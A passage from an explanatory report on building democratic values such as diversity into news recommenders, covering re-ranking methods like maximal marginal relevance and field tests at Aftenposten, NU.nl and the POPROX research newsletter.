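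NDCG also doesn't show how often people clicked. If readers of the fresher lists had clicked half as often but on articles in the same positions, the score would have been the same. People tend to click whatever is at the top, which makes any ranking look more accurate. Clicks can't show whether readers felt better informed or were glad to find a particular article.

FD invited only long-term readers, who had to opt in, and ran other tests at the same time, including changes to font sizes and section order. Someone who visits a general news site twice a week might react quite differently, particularly to a ranking that puts Wednesday's small story above Monday's big one.

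### Later studies of surprise in the news

Since then, researchers have asked readers about surprise directly. Wieland, von Nordheim and Kleinen-von Königslöw (2021), in *One Recommender Fits All?*, had 588 German internet users search for a topic and read an article about it. The software then recommended the most similar article in its database, the least similar or a random one. On average, people found more similar recommendations more pleasant and enriching. On five-point scales, satisfaction was 0.67 points higher for each extra point of novelty and 0.22 points lower for each extra point of unexpectedness. People seemed to want new facts about the topic they had chosen.

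The search probably explains part of this. Someone who has just looked up rent control has reason to be annoyed by an article about opera, but might enjoy the same article while browsing. Wieland and colleagues make the same point about their design.

They also asked how strongly people felt a duty to keep informed. In the regression, people with a strong sense of duty disliked unexpected articles more than other people did. In the discussion, the researchers contradict this finding and advise publishers to give these readers more diverse news. A publisher that followed this advice would send the most unexpected articles to the readers who, according to the regression, liked them least.

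In *Surprise me!*, Lin, Trilling and colleagues (2025) let people decide when they wanted a surprise. They built a Dutch news app that showed nine articles at a time, with the middle one hidden in a "surprise box". The box always contained a random article. The other eight articles were also random for 61 people, while for 57 they resembled what the person had clicked before.

The box's share of clicks was 11 percentage points higher in the personalised group. It averaged 14% across both groups, which implies about 9% in the random group and 20% in the personalised one. Random clicking would give the box 11% of clicks, so its share in the personalised group was almost twice that. Many people in that group complained about repetitive news, including too many articles about the weather.

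The personalisation was deliberately simple, so a commercial recommender might not bore people as quickly. Participants also got a €10 voucher for collecting enough points in the app, and fewer than half of the 257 who signed up used it long enough to be in the analysis. Still, the experiment is good evidence that people will look for variety when a feed is very narrow and there is an obvious way to leave it.

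In the random group, people rated articles from the box 0.6 points less relevant, on a scale from 0 to 5, than the other articles they opened. Hiding an article may make it seem less relevant, but a simpler explanation is that people could choose the other articles by their headlines. A newsroom could test this by showing half of its readers the headline on the box.

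## Building the values into the ranking

FD's freshness formula reordered articles after the recommender had scored them. Engineers can also introduce a value earlier, by changing which articles the recommender considers or what it learns to predict. They can also introduce it later, by reserving places in the finished list.

### Four places to intervene

| Where the value enters | What it changes | Main cost | What an editor can inspect |
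|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate pool | Which articles have a chance | No guarantee that anyone sees them | The list of candidates |
| Training objective | Every score | Retraining, with effects that are hard to predict | Only the resulting lists |
| Re-ranking | The order of the candidates | Some predicted interest | The formula and its weights |
| Rules and reserved places | Particular positions | Weak articles on days with little to choose from | The rule and every case where it applied |

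At Aftenposten, editors choose the candidate pool by hand. According to *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services*, rules guarantee a minimum number of articles of certain types, such as opinion pieces, and limit how long stories from some sections stay in the pool. An opinion piece can still end up so far down the page that hardly anyone reaches it.

A value in the training objective affects everything the model does, but editors can't see it in the model's numbers. None of the nine organisations that Kareem and colleagues studied used algorithms designed to explain a model's decisions. Three had dashboards for the newsroom. Otherwise, engineers mostly checked by hand, for example by looking up what a few readers had clicked.

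Re-ranking works with almost any model, and the formula is often short enough to publish. Instead of recalculating scores, some methods merge two lists or prune one, as the Dutch news site NU.nl has done. But a re-ranker can't add an article that isn't among the candidates. *Democratizing News Recommenders* cites a study in which re-ranking barely increased diversity because the candidates were too similar.

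Reserving places on the page is the easiest method to understand. *Empowering Editors*, by Klimashevskaia, Elahi and colleagues, describes the front page of VG, a national Norwegian newspaper. Editors fill most of the page, and the top three rows are usually hard news that is free to read. An algorithm fills some of the other places with soft news from behind the paywall, choosing articles likely to make the reader subscribe. The algorithm can't replace the day's main news with celebrity stories, however well they sell subscriptions.

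Klimashevskaia and colleagues compared the paywalled articles that editors and the algorithm put on the page in June 2023. The editors showed a few popular articles often, while the algorithm spread its choices much more evenly. On the Gini index, where 0 means that every article appears equally often, the editors scored 0.83 and the algorithm 0.46. The variety of topics was nearly the same for both. Readers clicked on 3% of the algorithm's articles and 2% of the editors', but the two didn't have the same positions or the same articles to choose from.

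Simple rules can also have odd results. An engineer told Kareem and colleagues that if a "most read" list counts reads from the past 24 hours, the top story at four in the afternoon is the one that was popular yesterday.

### Maximal marginal relevance

The best-known re-ranking formula comes from text search. Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, wanted to avoid giving people several documents that repeat each other. Maximal marginal relevance (MMR) builds a list one item at a time and gives each remaining item this score:

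MMR = w × relevance − (1 − w) × highest similarity to any item already chosen

The weight w is between 0 and 1. Suppose article A is already on the list, and the system has to choose between B, which the reader would probably like but which resembles A, and C, which is less appealing but different.

| Article | Relevance | Similarity to A | Score if w = 0.9 | Score if w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
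| B | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0.675 | 0.325 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.520 | 0.360 |

B comes next with a weight of 0.9 and C with a weight of 0.7; the order changes at about 0.74. Choosing C means giving up 0.25 points of relevance to reduce similarity by 0.7 points, and the weight determines whether that trade is worthwhile. Click records can help engineers estimate relevance, but they can't show how much relevance a newspaper should give up for variety. Setting the weight is therefore an editorial decision, even when an engineer copies the value from an example.

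The effect of the weight also depends on the scales of the scores it combines. If engineers replace the model with one that predicts click probabilities, the relevance of B and C might become 0.085 and 0.06. B and C now swap places at a weight of about 0.97, so an unchanged weight of 0.9 puts C next instead of B, which changes the newspaper's policy.

The definition of similarity matters as much here as it does for intra-list distance. If B is a reply that disagrees with A but shares most of its words, and C is a soup recipe, software that compares words will replace B, the only opposing view, with C when the weight is lowered to get more diversity. If the software compares positions instead, the similarity between A and B might be 0.1, and B would rank above C at any weight.

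### Weights, minimums and targets

Maximal marginal relevance (MMR) uses a weighted sum, so a high score on one value can make up for a low score on another. A newspaper can instead require a minimum, such as one article opposing a disputed law in every list, or set a target distribution, such as two articles supporting the law and one opposing it.

An example with three readers shows the difference. Suppose a newspaper has three articles for the law and three against it, and recommends three of the six to each reader. Ida's predicted interest in the articles for the law is 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, and her predicted interest in those against it is 0.60, 0.58 and 0.55. Lars has the same scores for the articles in favor, but 0.40, 0.38 and 0.35 for those against. Mona has Ida's scores with the two sides swapped.

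| Method | Ida | Lars | Mona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted interest only | 3 for | 3 for | 3 against |
| Add 0.36 to articles against the law | 3 against | 3 for | 3 against |
| At least one article against | 2 for, 1 against | 2 for, 1 against | 3 against |
| Target of two for and one against | 2 for, 1 against | 2 for, 1 against | 2 for, 1 against |

The bonus of 0.36 replaces Ida's whole list but leaves Lars's unchanged. A bonus of 0.25 would give Ida a mixture but still leave Lars with three articles supporting the law. No single bonus works for everyone, because its effect depends on the gap in interest it has to overcome. MMR is less prone to such jumps, since it lowers an article's score only when something similar is already on the list.

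The minimum gives Ida and Lars an opposing view but doesn't help Mona, who sees only opponents of the law. A second minimum, of one article for the law, would fix this. The target treats all three readers alike and lowers the total predicted interest of Mona's list the most, from 2.55 to 2.08.

Weighted sums work well when editors are willing to trade one value for another, such as a little freshness for a much better story, but they are a poor way to guarantee anything. A minimum suits something readers shouldn't miss, and a target suits a newspaper that cares about proportions, as supporters of the participatory and deliberative models do. But minimums and targets can be impossible to meet. If a list of three must have two political stories, one local story and one investigation, and no story fits more than one description, somebody has to decide in advance which requirement to relax.

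### Random walks with a target

*D-RDW* (diversity-driven random walks) combines click prediction with a target distribution. The method starts with a network that connects readers to the articles they have clicked. A random walk goes from a reader to an article she has read, then to someone else who read it, and then to another article that person read. Articles that many walks reach are probably interesting to her. Nobody has clicked on a new article yet, so the software finds the three most similar articles in the network and connects the new one to everyone who read them.

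After removing what the reader has already seen, the software looks for a set of 20 articles that meets the target. The paper's example is a list with 15 political articles and 10 with a positive tone, so at least five have to be both. If several sets qualify, the software picks the one that the walks were most likely to reach, although editors could tell it to prefer the newest. If no set of 20 meets the target, it looks for a smaller one with the same proportions and fills the remaining places with random articles.

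The researchers used the *Informfully Recommenders* software to test this on 15,339 Ekstra Bladet readers and a pool of more than 4,400 articles. The target was their version of a deliberative recommender, and it differed greatly from what the newspaper publishes:

| Parties mentioned | Share of articles (%) | Target (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Government parties | 2.7 | 15 |
| Opposition parties | 0.9 | 15 |
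| Both | 0.4 | 15 |
| Independent or foreign parties | 17.0 | 15 |
| None | 79.1 | 40 |

Articles that mention a political party make up 21% of the newspaper but would make up 60% of each list. If the test pool had the same shares as the dataset, only about 18 of its articles mentioned both government and opposition parties, and every reader's list needed three of them. The paper describes this target as one of many possible targets, but a tabloid's editors would probably want to help choose it.

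D-RDW met the targets for parties and sentiment. A re-ranker that applied the same target to the output of ordinary neural models also met them, which weakens the paper's argument for building diversity into the model itself. However, the re-ranker could choose from thousands of articles here, and on a live site it might have only a dozen. MMR came close to the target but didn't match it. On one measure, its lists were more varied in party mentions than the target required, because MMR selects for differences rather than particular shares.

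D-RDW had two clearer advantages. Its lists for different readers had more in common, with a fragmentation score of 0.39 against 0.58 to 0.62 for the re-ranked neural models. It also used about 12 watt-seconds of energy per list, while the neural models used 51 to 70 even before re-ranking. Most of D-RDW's energy apparently went into meeting the target, since a similar random walk without a target used only 1.3 watt-seconds.

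It is unclear how much readers would lose. D-RDW's AUC was 55.4%, about the same as the neural models' 54.9% to 56.4% and only slightly better than chance. But these figures only measure how well each model's scores predicted clicks, so they don't show whether anyone would want to read the finished lists.

### Changing the candidates

*Democratizing News Recommenders* adds diversity when the system chooses candidates. Its method, Aspect-Aware Candidate Generation (A2CG), describes an article by five aspects: content, sentiment, category, political leaning and frame. For each aspect, software converts the article into a list of numbers and replaces that list with the closest entry in a fixed codebook, so five codes represent the article. A model then predicts the codes of the next article a reader would choose, much as a language model predicts the next word.

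To broaden the candidates, the system reverses some of the predicted aspects by multiplying their numbers by −1 and searches for articles close to the altered prediction. Two settings control how many aspects it reverses and how often. Developers can change them without retraining the model, so one system could serve both a liberal newspaper and a deliberative one.

Reversing the numbers for political leaning doesn't necessarily select articles with the opposite opinion. In the paper's example, a group of readers mostly read non-political news. When the system always reversed four aspects, politically neutral articles rose from 15% to 49% of the candidates, while left-leaning articles rose only from 2% to 5% and right-leaning ones from 1% to 4%. These readers would get more political news but still few opposing arguments.

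The paper scores each set of candidates by how close its DART metrics come to the targets for each democratic model, with 1 as a perfect match. In the MSN News data, simple baselines did better than A2CG on all four:

| Democratic model | A2CG with suitable settings | A simple baseline | How the baseline chose candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 0.579 | 0.604 | Similar to the reader's average past article |
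| Participatory | 0.615 | 0.760 | At random from 50 groups of similar articles |
| Deliberative | 0.561 | 0.869 | At random from 50 groups of similar articles |
| Critical | 0.549 | 0.570 | Similar to the reader's average past article |

The paper defends A2CG by arguing that it can move between the models, while each baseline has a fixed bias. This is convenient, but a newsroom that has chosen a deliberative policy would do better with random selection, at least by these scores.

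The scores are doubtful. The same baseline, which selects more of what the reader usually reads, scored best for both the liberal and the critical model. Few supporters of the critical model would accept that result. The A2CG setting for the critical model also made the candidates for one group of readers less emotional, with 55% neutral in tone, although that model calls for emotional articles.

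Reversing more aspects doesn't always make the recommendations more diverse. Intra-list distance rose from 0.56 with no reversal to 0.70 when the system always reversed three aspects, but fell to 0.59 when it reversed all five. This is probably because the candidates then all differed from the reader's past articles in the same way, which made them more like each other.

Old click records can't show whether readers would have wanted these candidates, because MSN News never showed most of them to those readers. The test also stopped before the final ranking, where a recommender that predicts clicks could put the familiar candidates at the top and undo much of what the candidate selection achieved.

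### A contest that rewarded only clicks

When Ekstra Bladet supplied the data for the 2024 RecSys Challenge, it told entrants that it was interested in editorial values as well as accuracy. The organisers gave entrants an overview of measures such as diversity and serendipity but ranked entries by AUC, so improving the other measures did not raise a team's position on the leaderboard.

In *Recommendations for the Recommenders*, Heitz, Inel and Vrijenhoek (2024) describe entering a system designed for diversity in a challenge to predict which of about 11 displayed articles a reader had clicked. The system used random walks without a target distribution and ignored clicks on articles that people had left within two seconds. When the walks couldn't connect a reader to any of the displayed articles, the system ranked the newest first.

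| System | AUC | Intra-list diversity | Novelty | Serendipity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top three entries (average) | 76.4% | 0.63 | 5.8 | 0.76 |
| Ekstra Bladet baseline | 56.8% | 0.84 | 3.1 | 0.79 |
| Random-walk entry | 50.05% | 0.75 | 11.1 | 0.81 |

The top entries predicted clicks far better than the others and had the lowest diversity and serendipity. Their average AUC is well below the 88–89% that the two leading teams scored in the final results, so these figures may come from a different stage of the contest.

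Heitz and colleagues see a clear trade-off here, although they think better methods could avoid it. The evidence for a trade-off is weak. Their own entry was hardly better than guessing, and the baseline beat it on both accuracy and diversity. They attribute their entry's high novelty to the rule that favours new articles, not to the random walks. With the organisers' common pool of 250 articles, the winner's lists were slightly more diverse than random ones. A system's effect on diversity evidently depends on the articles it can choose from.

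Kruse, Lindskow and colleagues (2025) stress in *Why Design Choices Matter in Recommender Systems* that the contest's best models had similar accuracy but very different results on other measures. A publisher could therefore set a minimum accuracy and then choose the qualifying system that best fits its values.

Heitz and colleagues recommend separate leaderboards for separate values and live tests of the best entries on each. They also suggest that Ekstra Bladet could have asked teams to predict clicks while matching the newspaper's typical amount of soft news and mix of political actors. This would have set a target distribution, and the organisers would have had to define "typical".

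### Personalisation with a limited weight

In Aftenposten's experiment, a data analyst, a product manager, a deputy manager from the news desk and the team behind Schibsted's recommendation software set the weights by hand and reviewed the results with the newsroom. They limited personal interest to 20% of the score because a larger share might hide important new stories from people who don't usually read about those topics.

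The test ran for 34 days from the end of November 2023, with about 58,000 subscribers on mobile phones. Every three hours, the software used the past 21 days of clicks to identify readers with similar tastes. The analysis covered only articles placed automatically, not those placed by editors.

| Measure | Without personalisation | With personalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Click-through rate | 52.4% | 60.1% |
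| Articles seen per reader | 22.5 | 19.8 |
| Clicks per reader | 11.8 | 11.9 |
| Share of clicks on the most popular fifth of articles | 87.6% | 84.0% |
| Inequality between sections, articles shown (Gini) | 0.650 | 0.615 |
| Inequality between sections, clicks (Gini) | 0.552 | 0.542 |
| Different articles shown to the group per day | 142 | 245 |

The higher click-through rate comes almost entirely from less scrolling. Readers clicked about as often as before but saw 12% fewer articles. The paper treats this as saving readers effort, which is true for someone looking for a good story. It also means readers saw fewer headlines about things they weren't looking for. They didn't abandon articles more often after clicking, so the system doesn't seem to have gained clicks through misleading headlines.

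The results on variety are encouraging but limited, because they describe the whole group, and a group's reading can become more varied while each person's becomes narrower. If one person moves from a mixture to only football and another to only culture, the group may cover the sections just as evenly as before. The paper predicts better-informed readers in the long run, but these measures can't show that any individual read more widely. The 245 different articles a day also suggest that readers had less reading in common, which supporters of the deliberative model would consider a drawback. The stories that editors placed at the top for everyone limited this effect.

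The sections became more equal by the Gini index, but their order also changed. Among automatically placed articles, the Oslo section fell from third to eighth most shown. Politics fell from ninth to outside the top ten, and football entered it. Commentary and debate moved up, and some political stories probably appeared in the section for national news, so readers may not have got less politics overall. An editor who saw only the Gini index wouldn't have known to check whether they had.

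### Signs that a gain is not real

A system can improve a diversity score by adding irrelevant articles at the bottom of the list. Suppose a list has five articles on the same topic, each at a distance of 0.2 from the others. If the system replaces the fifth with an unrelated one at a distance of 0.9 from the rest, the average distance rises from 0.20 to 0.48, but someone who reads only the first three headlines notices no difference. A newsroom can detect this by calculating the score separately for the top three places and checking how often people click on the articles that produced the gain.

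D-RDW's random fillers carry a similar risk. The published procedure passes the target to the step that adds them, so a list could meet its target with articles that have no connection to the reader. Engineers should report the number of fillers next to the diversity score.

Adding a value to a weighted sum also reduces the influence of the others, as freshness did at FD. To see what a new value displaces, a newsroom has to keep measuring qualities that aren't in the formula. The D-RDW researchers deliberately left article categories out of their target but measured them anyway. Category variety didn't fall, but a random list had the most, so that score alone couldn't identify a good recommender.

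Finally, engineers can record how often a rule changes the list. If a rule requiring at least one opposing article never changes a list, either the lists already included one or the labels are wrong. If it changes nearly every list, the model rarely selects opposing articles without the rule, and readers may be getting one article they ignore in an otherwise one-sided selection. The newsroom might then do better to change the candidate pool or commission opposing articles that more people want to read.

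## Field tests of what readers click and notice

A newsroom that has built a value into its ranking can't tell from old clicks how readers will react, so it has to test the ranking on them. NU.nl, a free Dutch news site, did this in January 2025 because its editors worried that personalisation would narrow the range of topics each reader saw. *Enhancing Diversity in News Recommendations Increases Click-Through Rates* (Verachtert, Falk and Bauer, 2026) describes three methods the site tested and a survey of its readers. Verachtert and Falk work for DPG Media, which owns NU.nl.

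### Interleaving and pruning at NU.nl

NU.nl personalises three lists: five articles on the homepage directly below the eight that editors choose, five further down, and 20 on a "For you" page in the app. The recommender chooses from the past day's articles, usually 150 to 300, and ranks them by how closely their text resembles what the person has read.

Topic interleaving uses the site's six main sections: General, Sports, Media & Culture, Economy, Interact with us (games and questions for readers) and Other. The software sorts the articles in each section by predicted interest, takes the top article from each section in turn, and then repeats the cycle with the remaining articles. In the paper's example, a ranking has ten sports articles, then three on politics, two more on sport and one on the economy. Interleaving produces a list of six articles in the order sport, politics, economy,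 sport, politics, sport.

Six sections were too few. The fourth, fifth and sixth places often went to sections that the reader didn't care about, and the second article from a section was often very similar to the first. Using NU.nl's 25 subsections instead could have given a sports fan a list made up entirely of articles about different sports, which the editors found unacceptable.

The site therefore also tried pruning, which compares the articles' texts and ignores their sections. To fill a list of five, the software takes the ten articles with the highest predicted interest. It adds up each article's similarity to the others, removes the article with the highest total, and repeats this until five remain. Here is an invented example in which the software has to reduce four articles to two:

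| Article, by predicted interest | Similarity to A | To B | To C | To D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Ajax beat PSV | – | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| B. Ajax's coach on the win over PSV | 0.8 | – | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| C. PSV plan to sell their stadium | 0.6 | 0.5 | – | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| D. Council raises rents | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | – | 0.4 |

The software removes A first. The new totals are 0.6 for B, 0.7 for C and 0.3 for D, so it removes C next and keeps the interview and the story about rents. The reader loses the match report, which fit their interests best. This can happen because pruning, unlike maximal marginal relevance, doesn't weigh predicted interest once it has chosen the first ten articles. The remaining articles stay in order of interest, so the unusual ones tend to come last. Verachtert and colleagues see this as an advantage, because readers get their favourite topics first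 and can discover others further down.

NU.nl tested two versions of pruning. One used TF-IDF, which compares articles by their words and gives rare words more weight. The other used BERT, a language model that turns each text into a list of numbers, so articles with similar meanings can get similar numbers even if they use different words.

### What readers clicked

The site randomly divided its users into four equal groups for two weeks. One group got the ordinary personalised lists, and each of the others got lists varied by one of the three methods.

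| Method | Click-through rate | Average similarity within a list | Most common number of sections in a top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| No diversification | 11.61% | 0.17 | 2 |
| Topic interleaving | 10.74% | 0.16 | 5 |
| Pruning by TF-IDF | 11.62% | 0.13 | 2 |
| Pruning by BERT | 11.91% | 0.11 | 3 |

Lists pruned by BERT got about three more clicks per 1,000 displays than the ordinary lists, and interleaved lists got about nine fewer. Pruning probably helped because near-duplicates waste space. If all five articles are about the same match, a reader who doesn't want to read about football has nothing to click on.

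The results don't support the general claim in the paper's title. Pruning by TF-IDF also made the lists clearly less similar but had practically no effect on clicks. The similarity scores favour pruning by BERT, because the researchers calculated them with the same BERT numbers that this method uses for pruning. They acknowledge this and therefore judge the methods by clicks.

They attribute interleaving's poor result to its reliance on a few broad sections, but it may instead have lost clicks by including articles ranked too low. Interleaving can take an article from anywhere in the candidate pool, while pruning uses only the reader's ten best matches (or 40 for the "For you" page). NU.nl could test this explanation by interleaving only the top ten.

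The click-through rates in the table are hard to interpret because they are well above the paper's own traffic figures, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. According to those figures, readers click on about 6% of displays in the upper homepage list, 1% in the lower one and 6% on the "For you" page. The table is still useful for comparing the four groups, but not for comparing click-through rates with those of another site.

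### A difference that readers didn't notice

In March 2025, NU.nl asked visitors to its "For you" page whether the list offered a rich variety and whether it was relevant to them. A small pilot had shown that "variety" was a better word than "diversity", which people often associate with gender, ethnicity or political views. The questions appeared after a visitor had been on the page for 20 seconds. Every visitor got lists pruned by BERT for one week and ordinary lists the next. The site sent out about 11,000 surveys each week and received 182 responses in the first week and 184 in the second, or roughly 1.5%.

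On a scale from 1 to 5, the pruned lists averaged 3.69 for relevance and the ordinary lists 3.38, a statistically significant difference. The pruned lists scored slightly lower for perceived variety, at 3.48 against 3.67, but this difference was not quite significant (p = 0.059; a table caption gives 0.95, but the published test statistic fits the lower figure). If the two weeks were otherwise comparable, the true effect on perceived variety was probably between no change and a fall of about 0.4 points. Pruning therefore probably did not make the lists seem noticeably more varied, although it reduced their measured similarity by more than a third.

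Verachtert and colleagues suggest that people notice a change of topic more than a fall in the similarity of the texts. This is plausible, since interleaving raised the most common number of sections from two to five, which readers would easily notice, but reduced the similarity score only from 0.17 to 0.16. However, the survey didn't include interleaving, so it can't show whether readers would have found interleaved lists more varied.

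Readers need to notice the variety if the newsroom wants to keep the site from feeling narrow, as the staff of Ekstra Bladet did. In that case, readers' impressions matter most, and the similarity score is a poor proxy for them. If the newsroom only wants people to come across more subjects, a recommender can achieve this without their noticing.

The survey can't separate the effect of pruning the lists from differences between the weeks, and more responses wouldn't have fixed this. Readers rated the pruned lists in the first week and the ordinary lists in the second. If the news was more varied in the second week, or closer to readers' interests in the first, that would have affected all the answers from that week. The researchers report no major news events and normal traffic, but the news could still have differed between the weeks. They used this design because their survey tool couldn't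 identify users and so couldn't link answers to randomly assigned groups. The site could instead have alternated between the two kinds of list daily for a month, which doesn't require identifying anyone.

### A newsletter built for experiments

Most academic researchers have no news site where they can run such a test. The founders of POPROX, the research newsletter of Associated Press (AP) stories, examined 15 works on recommender systems from each of five periods. Seven of the 15 from 1994 to 2000 included an evaluation with ongoing users, but only one from 2018 to 2021 did. Over the same time, the number that used offline evaluation, such as tests on old records, rose from four to all 15.

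POPROX, a project of five American universities, has been live since January 2025. It sends a newsletter to subscribers who have agreed to take part in research, records their clicks and sends them surveys. Visiting researchers supply their own recommender and get ethical approval. *POPROX Brings Recommender-Systems Experiments Out of the Offline Lab* (2026) reports an eventual target of about 10,000 subscribers and compares the platform with earlier projects. One of them, NewsREEL, let researchers send recommendations to readers of real news sites from 2014 to 2017. Another, Informfully, provides an app for experiments, but researchers normally have to find their own participants.

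Higley and colleagues found published research less helpful than they had expected when they built POPROX. Some models learned a separate set of numbers for each article, which is useless for an article that has just appeared. They found no news studies that used the interests readers state when they sign up, although commercial services commonly ask for them. They also found little on how to combine a section of top stories chosen by editors with a personalised one. Methods for increasing diversity, improving fairness and reducing bias often couldn't work together, because each needed to control the final ranking.

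Almost no research existed on how people experience a recommender over time. Nobody seemed to know how long a change takes to have an effect, or how long the effect lasts after the change ends. Bart Knijnenburg, one of the platform's founders, said in Clemson University's *Is it possible to get your daily news in a smarter way?* that advertising rewards clicks instead of the long-term engagement the team wants to study.

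### Balancing domestic and world news

*Balancing Domestic and Global Perspectives* (Sun, Zent and colleagues, 2026) used POPROX to test whether a newsletter could get Americans to read a more even mix of domestic and world news. The study randomly assigned 120 subscribers to three equal groups for five weeks in May and June 2025.

The baseline group got newsletters whose topics matched each reader's past clicks. For the other two groups, the software also matched each newsletter to the mix of domestic and world news that AP had published that day. It filled the top ten places one at a time, choosing the article that gave the newsletter the highest score:

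Score = 0.15 × predicted interest − 0.25 × topic mismatch − 0.60 × location mismatch

Both mismatches are Kullback-Leibler divergences. The researchers tried 60 random combinations of weights on earlier data and picked the one that did best on a measure in which accuracy counted for 40% and each kind of match for 30%.

The newsletters moved much closer to AP's mix. In the baseline group, their divergence from it was about 0.06. The divergence was 97% lower in the group that got only the balanced selection and 92% lower in the group that also got rewritten previews. For example, if 60% of AP's stories were domestic and the rest were world news, a divergence of 0.06 would correspond to newsletters with about 76% domestic stories, and a 97% reduction would bring that down to about 63%.

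People's reading also moved closer to AP's mix. The divergence was about 0.10 for the articles baseline readers clicked on, and 93% and 92% lower in the other two groups. With the same invented figures, the domestic share of reading would fall from about 80% to 66%.

This doesn't show that readers became more interested in foreign news. They could only click on what was in the newsletter, so a more balanced selection would change their reading even if their tastes stayed the same. Sun and colleagues recognise that they can't separate the two effects. Comparing how often each group clicked on a world story when the newsletter included one would help. Readers may also have become more selective, since their existing interest in a topic predicted their clicks more strongly in the balanced groups.

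The study found no significant difference between the groups in how often people clicked on a recommended article, but it was so small that it could easily have missed a substantial gain or loss. The estimated odds of a click were 50% higher in the group that got only the balanced selection than in the baseline group, and even that difference wasn't significant.

The researchers analysed only the 67 of 120 participants who clicked on at least one article. As Higley and colleagues point out, many people read a newsletter's headlines without opening anything. Those people may have learned more about the rest of the world from a more balanced newsletter, but clicks don't measure what people learn from headlines.

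### Previews rewritten by a language model

The third group also received personalised headlines and summaries for the articles that the balanced selection had added. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, to connect each article to the reader's interests. If the reader had clicked on a similar enough article, the new preview referred to it. For example, someone who had read about Google's setback over a European fine got a headline that linked that story to the company's American court case. Otherwise the preview emphasised one of the reader's favourite topics, so a story about auroras on Jupiter was presented as one about advances in space imaging.

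In a pilot, the model linked the death of Virginia Giuffre to a change of leadership at 7-Eleven and presented both as stories of determination. The researchers then set a stricter similarity threshold, so only 10% of the articles in this group got a preview based on an earlier story. Another 32% got one based on a topic, and the rest kept their original previews.

The rewritten previews didn't make people's reading more balanced than the new selection alone had. Previews based on an earlier story had about 42% higher odds of a click than unchanged ones, but the result was only marginally significant, and the model had not chosen at random which previews to rewrite. It used this kind of preview only when the reader had already opened something similar, and such a reader might have clicked anyway. The analysis controlled for interest in the topic but not in that particular story. A better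 test would identify all the suitable articles and rewrite the previews for a random half.

### Choosing a baseline and a duration

All four groups in the NU.nl experiment got personalised lists, so it can't show whether personalisation narrows the range of topics, which was the editors' original worry. Testing that would have required a group whose members all got the same list. Aftenposten's experiment did have a baseline without personalisation, so it could address this question, at least for readers as a group.

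*Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* describes a test at Google News in which a better recommender got 30% more clicks on its recommendations, but total clicks on the homepage didn't increase, apparently because the recommendations took clicks from other parts of the page. NU.nl's results cover only the three personalised lists, so the same could have happened there.

Two weeks is short but not unusual. Other tests in the same review lasted from ten days, at Het Financieele Dagblad, to five months, at Forbes. A longer test is more likely to cover different kinds of news and show whether an effect wears off, but it needs a baseline group that runs at the same time. On POPROX, the odds of a click fell over the weeks, probably because new subscribers lost some of their initial enthusiasm. If the researchers had given everyone the baseline first and the balanced newsletter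 afterwards, they might have blamed the balanced newsletter for this decline.

The baseline newsletters also moved closer to AP's mix over the five weeks. Sun and colleagues think readers were naturally exploring both kinds of news, but the calculation may be partly responsible. Each week's divergence score included all the articles since the start. Chance affects the mix less as articles accumulate, so the divergence can fall even if the selection and the readers stay the same.

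### Separating what readers see from what they read

Many sites record only which articles they recommended and which ones readers clicked. But a recommended article may never appear on the reader's screen, and a reader can open an article without reading it. Aftenposten recorded an article as shown only when it was visible on the phone, and also measured how far people scrolled and how long they stayed.

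In *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, Park (2026) examined six months of records from a mobile news app. On days when the app had recorded a list of recommendations for a reader, only 11% of that reader's clicks were on articles in the list. With random lists drawn from the same day's recommendations, the figure would have been 9%. Most clicks came from headline sections in other parts of the app. An editor who varied only the recommended list would have changed a small part of what these people read.

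The number of articles a person clicks also limits how varied their clicks can be. Someone who sees 60 articles from eight categories and opens three can't have read about more than three categories. Park therefore compared each person's clicks with equally large random samples of their recommendations. On a scale where 1 means an even spread across categories, recommendations scored 0.29 higher than clicks before this correction. Among readers with at least five clicks, the corrected difference was only 0.03. By another measure, people still concentrated on fewer categories than the app had offered them.

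Overall shares also don't show who gets which articles. At NU.nl, interleaving and pruning by TF-IDF recommended about the same share of sport, but the share of clicks that went to sport differed substantially. Verachtert and colleagues think interleaving gave sports articles to everyone, while pruning gave them mainly to people who wanted them.

Neither the NU.nl nor the POPROX experiment measured political viewpoints. Pruning could reduce the variety of viewpoints because, like maximal marginal relevance, it can treat an opposing view as a near-duplicate. Balancing domestic and world news doesn't ensure that readers get both sides of a domestic dispute.

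### Asking enough readers

Surveys are the only direct way to find out whether people notice a change, but it is hard to get enough answers. POPROX sends its subscribers short weekly surveys, and Higley and colleagues report that very few people respond. In the study of domestic and world news, 28 participants returned at least one survey. People who had received rewritten previews were 16.67 percentage points more likely than the others to feel in control of their newsletter. That is one sixth, so in a group of six, one person's answer could account for the difference. Sun and colleagues present these results as trends, not statistical tests, but still suggest that balanced newsletters may make readers more civic-minded. Their survey also asked whether people had noticed a change in the balance of domestic and international news, but they don't report the answers.

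A newsroom needs roughly 400 answers per group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points on a five-point scale, assuming scores typically differ from the average by about one point. At NU.nl's response rate, it would have to ask about 24,000 people per group. A small newspaper could instead pay a panel of readers, or ask a few dozen people to compare two lists side by side. A side-by-side comparison can show whether people can see the difference, but not whether they would notice it when reading the news normally.

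## Experiments on tolerance, participation and polarisation

Clicks can show whether readers accept a ranking, but newsrooms usually justify building democratic values into a ranking by the effect on citizens. A newspaper that gives up clicks to make its readers more open-minded or more politically active has good reason to check whether they become so.

Most experiments measure tolerance, participation or polarisation. Tolerance is a willingness to understand, or at least put up with, views and people one disagrees with. Participation includes voting, signing petitions and talking about politics. Ideological polarisation is how far people's positions on issues lie from the middle, and affective polarisation is how much more they like their own political side than the other. Researchers measure affective polarisation by asking people to rate parties on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 degrees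 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives their own party 80 and its rival 20 has a gap of 60. Either kind of polarisation can change without the other, since people can hold strong views on migration, for example, without disliking those who disagree.

### Tolerance for opposing views

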